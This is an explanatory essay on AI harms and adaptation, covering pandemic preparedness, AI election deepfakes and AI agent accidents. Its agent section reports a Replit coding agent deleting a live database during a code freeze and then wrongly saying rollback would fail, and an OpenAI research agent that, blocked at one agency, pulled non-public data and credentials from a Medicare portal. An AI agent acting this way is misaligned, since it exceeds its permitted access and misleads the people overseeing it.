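A good respirator filters out an airborne virus whether it came from an animal or a laboratory, so hospitals can buy respirators before anyone knows what the next disease will be. Buying protective equipment during an outbreak can cost far more than buying it beforehand. Britain's National Audit Office found that the government spent £12.5 billion between February and July 2020 on equipment that would have cost £2.5 billion at the previous year's prices. Most of it had not arrived by July. A stockpile avoids these costs and delays, though someone has to replace masks as they expire and check that they fit the people who will wear them.

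South Korea's experience shows that defences can limit deaths before a vaccine exists. After MERS, a coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015, the government changed its laws so that it could approve tests and trace contacts quickly. The country recorded fewer than 1,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, while Britain, with a population about 30% larger, recorded more than 70,000. Mask-wearing habits and many other differences also contributed to the gap. Still, this is an example of the adaptation cycle working as it should, because a small outbreak led to better protection against a large one.

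Preparation costs far less than those losses. The British government has committed about £1 billion to its new pandemic strategy and announced over £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres, which take years to build. In October 2026 it added an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on early detection and faster vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' share is largely computing, access to their models and technical support, which can't pay for a factory or a warehouse of respirators. Their contribution is still a rare case of AI developers helping to cover the cost of adapting to AI.

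### Can preparation replace limits on models?

Society can't learn to handle engineered pandemics by trial and error, as it can with scams, so supporters of restrictions on models doubt that later measures can replace them. A simple calculation supports their view. If, for illustration, the chance of an engineered pandemic were 1% each year, the chance over 30 years would be 26%. Screening that halved the yearly risk would bring this down to 14%, a large improvement but still frighteningly high. If limits on models halved the yearly risk again, the 30-year chance would fall to about 7%. Giving up those limits because screening exists would therefore roughly double the remaining risk. Vaccines don't change these percentages much, though they can greatly reduce deaths if a pandemic occurs.

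The same reasoning counts against relying on the limits. Physical controls would still hinder an attacker who used an open-weight model without safeguards. Christine Wormuth, who heads NTI, therefore wants DNA screening to be one of several layers, along with managed access to sensitive tools.

A reply from public health is that most preparation is useful even if no attack ever comes. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins calls DNA screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness against outbreaks of any origin. Natural outbreaks are common. In May 2026 the World Health Organization declared an international emergency over an Ebola-type disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, and British officials used the Biothreats Radar during a hantavirus outbreak the same year. Such outbreaks give health services practice before any attack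 and show whether the system works.

This is a very good argument for spending the money, but a weaker one for relaxing limits on AI models. Natural outbreaks often involve pathogens doctors have seen before, while an attacker can choose one that has no vaccine or treatment. A country that handles influenza well could still do badly against a pathogen engineered to be more harmful.

The benefits to medicine aren't decisive either. A narrow limit on the most dangerous tasks, with access for verified scientists, is easiest to justify now, while most DNA suppliers have no visible screening and developing a new vaccine takes far longer than 100 days. The harm this limit does to research will be harder to justify if screening becomes common and vaccine development gets much faster, or if an equally capable model is already free to download.

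## Election deception: the New Hampshire robocall and Romania's annulled vote

Election deception means using false or disguised messages to change whether or how people vote. AI can imitate a candidate's voice, produce a video of something that never happened, or write posts for accounts that pose as ordinary supporters. In the causal chain, the use is sending the message, the initial harm is a deceived voter, and the impact is a lost vote or even the wrong winner.

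Timing matters more for election deception than for scams, because a bank can refund a customer months later but nobody can vote after the polls close. Corrections therefore have to reach voters within days. Once voting ends, the only way to undo the damage is to hold the election again, as Romania did in 2025.

### A $150 recording of Joe Biden

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democratic voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It urged them to "save" their vote for November, although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election.

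The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, reconstructed the operation in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. He emailed it to an acquaintance at 8:57 one morning and had two versions of the recording by 10:13. The acquaintance, a street magician from New Orleans, used voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs and received $150. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, a rival of Biden's for the nomination, but NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that the Phillips campaign denied any involvement.

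A calling company placed 9,581 calls in about an hour. Recipients saw the phone number of a well-known local Democrat, the treasurer of a group asking people to write Biden's name on the ballot. Kramer chose the number because people are more likely to answer a local call.

Nobody knows how many people listened to the message or stayed at home because of it. More than 120,000 people voted in the Democratic primary and Biden won easily, so the calls could not have changed the winner even if every one had lost him a vote. The calls harmed individual voters and the treasurer, who had to deal with a stream of confused callers.

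The calls were traced to Kramer, although he had told the magician that nobody could trace them because they showed a false number. An industry group that traces illegal calls found that many of these calls had entered the network through Lingo Telecom. Lingo named the firm that had sent it the calls, and by 7 February that firm had identified Kramer as the customer. Kramer admitted responsibility on 26 February, after the magician had told his story to NBC News.

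Investigators had a name in 17 days, which is quick, but the vote had taken place two weeks earlier. Other people corrected the message in time to help voters. The treasurer worked out what was happening from calls that came in during dinner, then spent that evening and the next day telling people the message was false. News outlets picked up the story on Monday morning, and the White House confirmed the same day that the recording was fake.

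### What deterrence remains

On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial or prerecorded" under a law on automated calls. Calls to mobile phones that use these voices therefore generally need the recipient's consent. The ruling confirmed that existing law covered such calls, so the agency didn't have to wait for Congress to pass a new one.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for a different offence, showing a false caller number with intent to defraud or cause harm. It checked 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the case was serious. If he had used his own number, the FCC could not have imposed this fine, however convincing the fake voice was.

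| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| FCC case against Lingo | $1 million settlement, with stricter checks on customers |
| FCC case against Kramer | $6 million fine, which he refuses to pay |
| Criminal trial, June 2025 | acquitted of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate |
| Civil case, November 2025 | $7,500 for each of three voters, which he refuses to pay, and a ban on similar conduct |

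At the trial, Kramer admitted organising the calls and said he had wanted to warn the public about AI. According to Insurance Journal (2025), he also argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The national party had refused to approve its date, although New Hampshire's delegates still took their seats at the convention. Jurors don't have to explain a verdict, so it is unclear which argument persuaded them. The acquittal may be a poor guide to how a court would treat the same call before a general election.

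In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that FCC fines bind no one until the Justice Department has sued and won before a jury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, so its deadline in Kramer's case is September 2029. The fine accrues no interest in the meantime. An administration with other priorities can let the deadline pass, and the fine would then never become binding.

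The civil ban has more force, because a court can punish someone who defies it. But Free Speech For People, a campaign group that gave the voters legal help, describes the order as directed at Kramer, so it does not bind other consultants. The three companies involved in the calls settled the same lawsuit.

Penalties therefore worked best against the businesses that carried the message, because a phone company has assets and needs to stay on good terms with its regulator. Kramer was acquitted, but he had risked decades in prison. That risk would still deter most political consultants, though it would matter much less to someone calling from abroad.

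State laws add some deterrence. By June 2026, more than 30 states had rules on AI-made media in political advertising, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. The most common type requires a label. In one early test, Oregon officials are investigating whether congressional candidate Jonathan Lockwood broke a two-year-old disclosure law with a series of AI videos (OPB, 2026). Lockwood has already lost the Republican primary, so any penalty can only influence future candidates.

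### Labels on AI-made content

Disclaimers on political ads that use AI are a defence against deception, but they can only work if campaigns use them. In May 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* identified 33 political ads made or altered with AI, of which 48% carried a disclaimer. By September the count had risen to at least 164 ads, of which only 31% carried one, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The true share is probably even lower, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers.

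No federal rule requires campaigns to put disclaimers on ads that use AI, and campaigns have a reason to leave them off. In a 2024 experiment, Brennen and colleagues at New York University found that an AI disclaimer made viewers think less of the candidate behind the ad.

When campaigns and platforms do use labels, the labels can also make people doubt true content. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. Participants assumed that an AI had written the whole story without supervision. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg and colleagues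 (2025) tested labels on social media posts with 7,579 Americans and found that the labels also reduced belief in posts that weren't misleading.

Suppose a voter sees 100 AI-made posts, of which 20 are false and 80 are true, and a label makes the voter five percentage points less likely to believe each one. On average, the label prevents one false belief and four true ones. It does more good than harm only if most of the labelled posts are misleading or if a false belief does much more damage than the loss of a true one.

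Patchy labelling may also make unlabelled AI ads more convincing. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues showed more than 5,000 people a mixture of true and false news headlines. When some of the false headlines carried warnings, people were more likely to believe the false ones without warnings. The warnings concerned accuracy rather than AI, but viewers used to seeing labels on AI ads could similarly be more likely to believe the 69% that have none.

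A label that states what is wrong with an item avoids much of this. "This recording is not Joe Biden" gives a voter more information than "made with AI", and harmless uses of AI go unlabelled. But someone has to check each item first, which takes too long in the last two days of a campaign.

### Warnings and fact-checks

Officials can also warn people before they see a fake. But Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found in two survey experiments that general warnings about deepfakes didn't help people tell real political videos from fake ones, and made them doubt the real ones.

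Specific warnings work better, but their effect is limited. In three experiments with fewer than 700 participants in total, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. They warned some participants beforehand that the video was fake. Many of those warned still let the video influence their judgement of the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning.

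Teaching people how manipulation works has had modest success. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short YouTube adverts about common tricks, such as emotional language and false choices. In a test of 22,632 users, those who had seen an advert were about 5% better at recognising the trick when tested within a day. Recognising a trick in a quiz question is easier than resisting it in an angry argument, so the benefit in practice may be smaller.

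Facts about how elections work seem more useful to voters than general suspicion. Carey and colleagues (2025) found in the United States and Brazil that explaining election security in advance increased confidence in the vote and reduced belief in fraud. New Hampshire could have used this approach cheaply. Voters who already know that voting in a primary doesn't stop them from voting in November can reject the fake call without judging whether the voice is real.

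Fact-checks are a remedy for people who already believe a false claim. In *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (2021), Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. They reduced false beliefs by an average of 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and much of the effect lasted more than two weeks. But Nyhan and colleagues (2020) found that correcting Donald Trump's claims made his supporters better informed without changing their opinion of him. Corrections should therefore work well against lies about voting rules, because voters want to get those right, and less well against smears of a candidate they already dislike.

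These experiments show the correction to everyone in the treatment group. Outside the laboratory, many people who see a fake never see the fact-check.

AI chatbots could fill some of that gap. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests that the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, ran between February and August. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. Voters would therefore do better to ask a chatbot whether a claim is true than whether a video is real.

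### The liar's dividend

When people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, for example, Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd at a Detroit airport rally, although thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it.

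Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured the effect in *The Liar's Dividend*, which reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, who then apologised, said nothing or claimed that the story was misinformation. The misinformation claim won back more support than an apology or silence when participants had read about the scandal, but it made little difference when they had seen a video.

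That exception may not last. The researchers ran their experiments between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake video was still rare. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026), Josephine Walker reports that experts fear voters will believe fake footage and start to doubt real footage. Repeating the experiments now would show whether video has lost its advantage.

General warnings about fake recordings also make it easier for a guilty politician to dismiss a real one, an effect known as the liar's dividend. A better defence is to make real recordings easier to verify. Some cameras can attach a digital signature that shows when a picture was taken and whether anyone has altered it since. This helps news agencies, but secret recordings made on ordinary phones, which are often the ones politicians most want to deny, usually have no signature.

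### AI's effect on elections from 2024 to 2026

Researchers found little damage from AI fakes in the 2024 elections, though many people had predicted disruption beforehand. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world and concluded that half involved no intent to deceive. Many of these were jokes, translations or openly artificial campaign material. In the other half, they thought, someone could have produced similar misinformation cheaply without AI.

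The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found just 27 AI-made items that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024, and no sign that they had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated around that year's major votes. PolitiFact came to the same conclusion about the American election, where people who wanted to mislead mostly used older methods such as real pictures with false captions.

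Campaigns used AI far more in the 2026 midterms. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that spending on AI-generated ads had passed $137 million by 19 October. The Wesleyan Media Project had put it at just under $80 million six weeks earlier. Most of the ads came from Republicans and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. Republicans then lost badly. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas.

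Talarico's victory shows that deepfakes don't always defeat a candidate, but it doesn't show that they had no effect, since he might have won by more without them. Most of the ads also came from the party that was losing support everywhere for reasons unrelated to AI.

Still, earlier research would predict small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ordinary political ads in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. On average, an ad changed a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and its estimated effect on voting intentions was under one percentage point. Most voters have already chosen a side, and they see many other messages. AI makes ads cheaper to produce but not necessarily more persuasive.

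An effect can be too small to measure and still decide a close election. Suppose a fake lowers support for a candidate from 50% to 49.5%. In a tied two-way race with 10 million voters, that would shift 50,000 votes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance, an experiment would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups, many times more than any of the experiments above had.

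Researchers face other obstacles. The ballot is secret, and people who see a fake in their feed often see it because they already agree with it. Private messages leave no public record, and counts of deepfakes miss the ones nobody has recognised. Ahmed describes an Iranian operation, which OpenAI reported in October 2026, that used ChatGPT to prepare almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. Real news outlets published some of the stories, so their readers had no reason to report anything suspicious.

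Past results may also be a poor guide to the effects of AI that can debate with voters. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans discuss the 2024 election with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, a larger shift than a typical video ad produces. In Canada and Poland, the shift was around 10 points. Participants had agreed to talk with the chatbot, but few voters would agree to talk with an obvious campaign bot. Still, the finding that AI had little influence in 2024 applies mainly to pictures, recordings and posts.

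### Romania's annulled vote

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, came first in Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. Most polls had put him below 10%, and he had declared no campaign spending. Elena Lasconi, a liberal, took the other run-off place, finishing fewer than 3,000 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu.

The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence reports on the campaign. On 6 December, with Romanians abroad already voting in the run-off, the court unanimously annulled the whole election.

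The intelligence reports described a coordinated effort on TikTok. About 25,000 accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote, including almost 800 that had been created in 2016 and had done little since. One TikTok user had paid $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu. TikTok had also failed to mark his videos as election material, as Romanian law required, so they spread more widely than those of his rivals. The reports compared these methods to Russian operations elsewhere but gave no proof that Russia had directed them.

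Very little of the campaign depended on generative AI, and neither the reports nor the judgment identifies a deepfake that mattered. The campaign relied on paid influencers, fake supporters and an algorithm that recommends videos people seem to like. Even without new technology, enough accounts posting the same name in comments can make a candidate look popular, and the algorithm may then show him to more people.

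The court nevertheless mentioned AI, holding that the campaign had manipulated voters and denied candidates an equal chance through the "non-transparent" use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence. It also held that undeclared money had paid for part of the campaign. The court considered that these breaches had affected every stage of the election, and it annulled the vote under its general constitutional duty to see that presidential elections follow the law. No candidate had asked for the annulment on these grounds, and the judges didn't estimate how many votes the campaign had changed.

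### Objections and later inquiries

Lasconi, who had qualified for the run-off, condemned the decision as an attack on democracy. US Vice President JD Vance accused Romania of cancelling an election on the "flimsy suspicions" of an intelligence agency.

The most careful criticism came from the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. Its January 2025 report accepted that a court may annul an election because of online campaigning, but only in exceptional circumstances, under clear rules, and if the violations could have affected the result. The report said a court should set out the violations and the evidence, and should not rely on classified intelligence alone, because outsiders cannot check it. It did not rule on whether the Romanian court was right, but the Romanian judgment is only a few pages long and falls well short of the report's standard.

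Georgescu took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared it inadmissible in 2025. The right to free elections that he invoked covers the choice of a legislature, not a president. The court therefore did not assess the evidence against his campaign.

Later findings have partly supported and partly complicated the intelligence reports. In February 2025 Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, reported that accounts had flooded the comments under popular videos with Georgescu's name and that influencers had promoted him, some perhaps unknowingly. In September Romania's prosecutor general described a wider online campaign with links to Russia. He also sent Georgescu for trial over an alleged plot to cause violent unrest, but that plot dates from after the annulment, so a conviction would not show that anyone had manipulated the vote.

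Other findings suggest domestic rather than Russian involvement. The Romanian news site Snoop reported in December 2024 that tax investigators had traced the money for one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which was part of the government. The influencers described an ideal president without naming anyone, and many commenters answered with Georgescu's name. The party denied intending to help him.

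TikTok reported removing more than 27,000 fake accounts that had promoted Georgescu and a nationalist party. But according to company documents that a US congressional committee published in February 2026, TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a 25,000-account network associated with his campaign. Both statements can be true if someone outside the campaign bought the fake support, and who bought it matters when a court is deciding whether to punish the candidate.

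### The proof an annulment needs

Annulment is the strongest remedy for election deception because it corrects the lie and removes the false result. But it also cancels the votes of everyone who wasn't deceived. More than nine million Romanians had voted, so a court should need much better evidence to annul an election than a platform needs to delete a video.

Proving that a campaign broke the rules doesn't show that it changed the result. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third. To put Georgescu in the run-off, the campaign would have needed to win him about one in six of his votes if those voters would otherwise have stayed at home, or about half as many if they would all otherwise have voted for Ciolacu. This is possible, since advertising tends to work better for unknown candidates than for famous ones, and Georgescu rose very quickly. But corruption, inflation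 and anger at the main parties also helped him, and counting suspicious accounts can't separate their effects from the campaign's.

No court could obtain exact proof of changed votes, so requiring it would make annulment impossible. The Venice Commission's more realistic test is whether the violations could have affected the result. A court could compare the winning margin with the number of people who saw the illegal material, publish the data and let the candidate challenge it. Undeclared spending is easier to prove than persuasion because it leaves bank records. A legal threshold for how much undeclared spending would justify annulment would also give candidates fair warning.

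Doing nothing was also risky. If the suspicions were right, Romania might have spent five years with a president who won because of an illegal campaign. Annulling the vote before the run-off was less disruptive than removing a president from office would have been. Making TikTok mark Georgescu's videos properly during the campaign would have been better still, because the mistake was then affecting his visibility and no votes would have had to be cancelled.

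Election officials barred Georgescu from the rerun in March 2025, and the Constitutional Court upheld their decision. George Simion, a nationalist who supported him, won 41% in the first round on 4 May. In 2024 Simion and Georgescu had won about 37% between them, so the annulment had not weakened their side. In the run-off on 18 May, Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, beat Simion by 54% to 46%. Turnout was 65%, up from 53% in the annulled first round. Romanians evidently still thought voting was worthwhile, though high turnout can reflect alarm as easily as trust.

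Simion conceded defeat, but within days he followed the precedent and asked the Constitutional Court to annul this election too, alleging interference by France and Moldova. The judges unanimously refused.

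## Accidents caused by AI agents: detection, reporting and recovery

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions in software or the physical world with little supervision. It can cause damage during an ordinary task even when no one intends harm. In the causal chain, the use is putting the agent to work, the initial harm is a damaging action such as deleting a file, and the impact is the consequences, such as lost orders or a cancelled operation.

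Criminal penalties do little to deter accidents. But the company that runs an agent usually wants to avoid accidents too, so society can expect more cooperation from it than from a fraudster.

### A deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a "code freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

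The agent then wrote that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work in this case. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. LatestLY quotes his post: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback also reverses database changes.

The loss was small because a copy of the data survived and because Lemkin checked what the agent had told him. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could have restored in minutes. A company should therefore find out in advance how to undo an agent's actions, and shouldn't rely on the agent's account of the damage.

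Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Fortune (2025) reports that the company began separating development databases, where programmers test changes, from the live databases that customers depend on. Replit also improved its rollbacks and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. It now connects the agent's sessions to the development database, so a similar command should destroy only test data.

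Recovery still has limits. Replit's *Data recovery* explains that customers on one of its plans can restore a live database to any point in the past seven days. That is enough for a deletion, which people notice at once, but it may not be enough if an agent corrupts some prices and nobody notices for two weeks. Restoring a database also discards good changes along with bad ones. If a shop restores its database to noon to undo a mistake it found at 6 p.m., it has to re-enter the afternoon's orders.

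A few days later, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted files belonging to Anurag Gupta, as the engineer Vanlightly described. Gupta was only trying the tool out, so little depended on the files. Trying an agent first where nothing important can go wrong is one of the easiest precautions.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental agent to research how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figures. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

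This resembles displacement, although no criminal was involved. The first agency's controls worked, and the agent then went to another agency with weaker controls. Accidents can therefore be displaced too, if an agent keeps looking for other ways to finish its task.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) summarises OpenAI's account, in which the agent ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files, login credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote some files, but did not obtain any individual's records. Some of this is still disputed. The news site The Record found that the portal had allowed guest access since March 2025, and Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether the episode counted as a hack. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs by early October, so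 outsiders couldn't settle the question.

The flaw in the portal went unconfirmed for 88 days after the breach. The dates in Information Age's timeline divide that delay into stages.

| Period in 2026 (Australian time) | What was happening | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew but had not told the agency | 29 |
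| 10 to 15 September | Services Australia, which runs the portal, read the email and confirmed the flaw | 5 |

OpenAI knew about the flaw by 12 August. If it had told Services Australia then, the agency could have started repairs four weeks sooner, changed any exposed credentials and checked whether anyone else had used the same flaw. Other public bodies could also have checked their own systems. OpenAI's agents had entered or probed systems at three other public bodies, including a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales that OpenAI told only on 18 September. Earlier notice could not have prevented the original breach, and there is no public evidence that the delay harmed anyone.

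OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to investigate and give a full account. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company has since conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The account it gave after waiting was still unreliable. Its email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later public statement said the model had retrieved some. A quick warning followed by corrections would have served the agency better.

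The government lost time as well. OpenAI emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they read the message about 35 hours after it arrived. A weekend followed, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the officials who coordinate responses to cyberattacks. An official inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, criticised the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure. It also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious hacking but were not designed for an incident like this one.

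The largest part of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach. The company found it only while reviewing old test runs, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI apologises and describes its changes in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It has blocked live internet access in these research environments and now gives agents stored copies of web pages. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff to the Australian activity. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but if it is true, the monitoring would save more time than any reporting deadline.

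The agent was an internal model without the safeguards that public models usually have. Toner's adaptation buffer therefore did not help Australia. Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but not from accidents while its developer is testing it.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. They didn't realise the reactor was losing cooling water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

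Perrow argued that two features make such accidents inevitable when they occur together. The first is interactive complexity, where small failures can combine in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, where there is so little slack that one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture doesn't shut the library. A nuclear plant has both features. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, though they may still be rare.

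In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND Corporation paper, Jackson (2026) applies Perrow's theory to AI agents. Companies are adding agents to systems that were already complex, the agents act faster than people can follow, and computers are more interconnected than when Perrow wrote. Jackson concludes that society should assume a future of "inevitable normal AI accidents". He cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

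Jackson is mainly interested in competition. He argues that a company or country should judge AI by the benefits that remain after it has paid for the accidents. Suppose one company adopts agents immediately and gains £10 million a year but loses £6 million a year to accidents. A rival spends a year preparing, then gains the same £10 million a year and loses only £3 million. By the end of the third year, the rival is ahead by £14 million to £12 million. This result depends on the size of the losses, which nobody can yet estimate well. If accidents cost the first company only £1 million a year, the rival would fall further behind each year unless its preparations kept its own losses to £1 million or less.

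Other researchers doubt that such accidents are inevitable. Studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control describe organisations that run dangerous, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents, thanks to constant training, spare capacity and junior staff who can halt operations. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that even Three Mile Island was preventable. A valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, as one later did at Three Mile Island, but the lesson had not reached the operators there.

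Neither agent incident clearly fits Perrow's theory. At Replit, one agent with access to live data issued a destructive command, a simple failure with a simple fix. The Medicare portal had an ordinary security flaw. These cases are good evidence that companies have neglected basic precautions, but they do little to show that precautions can't work. Jackson's conclusion will become more persuasive as companies connect many agents to each other and to the same payment systems or power networks.

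### Reversible actions, backups and manual operation

If some accidents are unavoidable, it makes sense to loosen the coupling, so that one mistake does limited damage and people have time to correct it. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and one in 100,000 is destructive, causing ten accidents a day. If the company can reverse 99% of them, it suffers a lasting loss about once every ten days. Halving the agents' error rate would extend that interval to 20 days, while making 99.9% of the accidents reversible would extend it to 100 days.

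Narrow permissions reduce the number of accidents that can do serious harm. An agent that answers questions about sales needs to read the database but not to change it. One that pays invoices can have a daily spending limit. Human approval is best saved for actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending money abroad. Requiring it for every step would be safer in theory, but it removes most of the benefit of using an agent, and people soon approve requests without reading them.

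For other actions, a delay can serve the same purpose. A system can keep deleted files in a holding area for 30 days, or hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. The delay causes little disruption and gives people a chance to notice a mistake.

Backups protect against an agent only if the agent can't delete them too, so they need separate passwords and preferably a separate provider. They also need testing. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted a live database by mistake. The company then discovered that none of its five backup methods was working properly. It recovered most of the data from a copy an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier.

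Someone must also be able to stop an agent quickly. In August 2012 faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, bought and sold shares uncontrollably for about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Staff didn't know which part was at fault, and one attempted fix made the problem worse. A shutdown procedure should therefore state who can switch off which systems without asking permission, and how to cancel an agent's passwords and pending orders. It should also explain what else will stop working, since a half-finished task may itself be dangerous.

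Stopping an agent is much easier if people can take over its job. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in 2019, staff ran many of its plants by hand and the company paid no ransom. The attack still cost it tens of millions of dollars. A company that has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work by hand will not have this option, even if it has a good written plan.

In a survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, 71% of organisations had never run an exercise in responding to an AI incident, according to *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026).

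### Liability and insurance for agents

Liability for agents can give companies a reason to prevent losses, as Britain's refund rule for scams does. The law on agents is still developing. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a small sum to a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information. The same reasoning could also apply to agents, because it holds a company responsible for the tools it chooses to use.

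EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new rules that make producers of defective products, including software, liable without proof of negligence. The rules cover death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data. They exclude data used for professional purposes, so a business in Lemkin's position would have to rely on its contract with the software company or on other law.

After the Medicare breach, the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore advised organisations to prioritise strong contractual protection along with better security. Contractual protection works when an organisation hires the agent's provider, but Services Australia had not hired OpenAI for this task, so contract terms would not have helped. Those who have no contract with the provider need general liability law to protect them, and they first need to find out whose agent it was.

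Insurance can pay for losses that a small company could not bear, and an insurer can require tested backups as a condition of cover, as fire insurers require sprinklers. But AI accidents may be harder to insure than fires. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing £1 million. If the accidents are independent, the insurer pays about £10 million in a typical year and rarely more than £20 million. If all the companies use the same model and one faulty update can affect them all, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then £1 billion at once. The average annual cost is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive a £1 billion loss. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

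### Reporting duties in California, New York and Europe

Three laws require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover companies that train the largest models. The EU's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models and developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

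| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | "Critical safety incidents" | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
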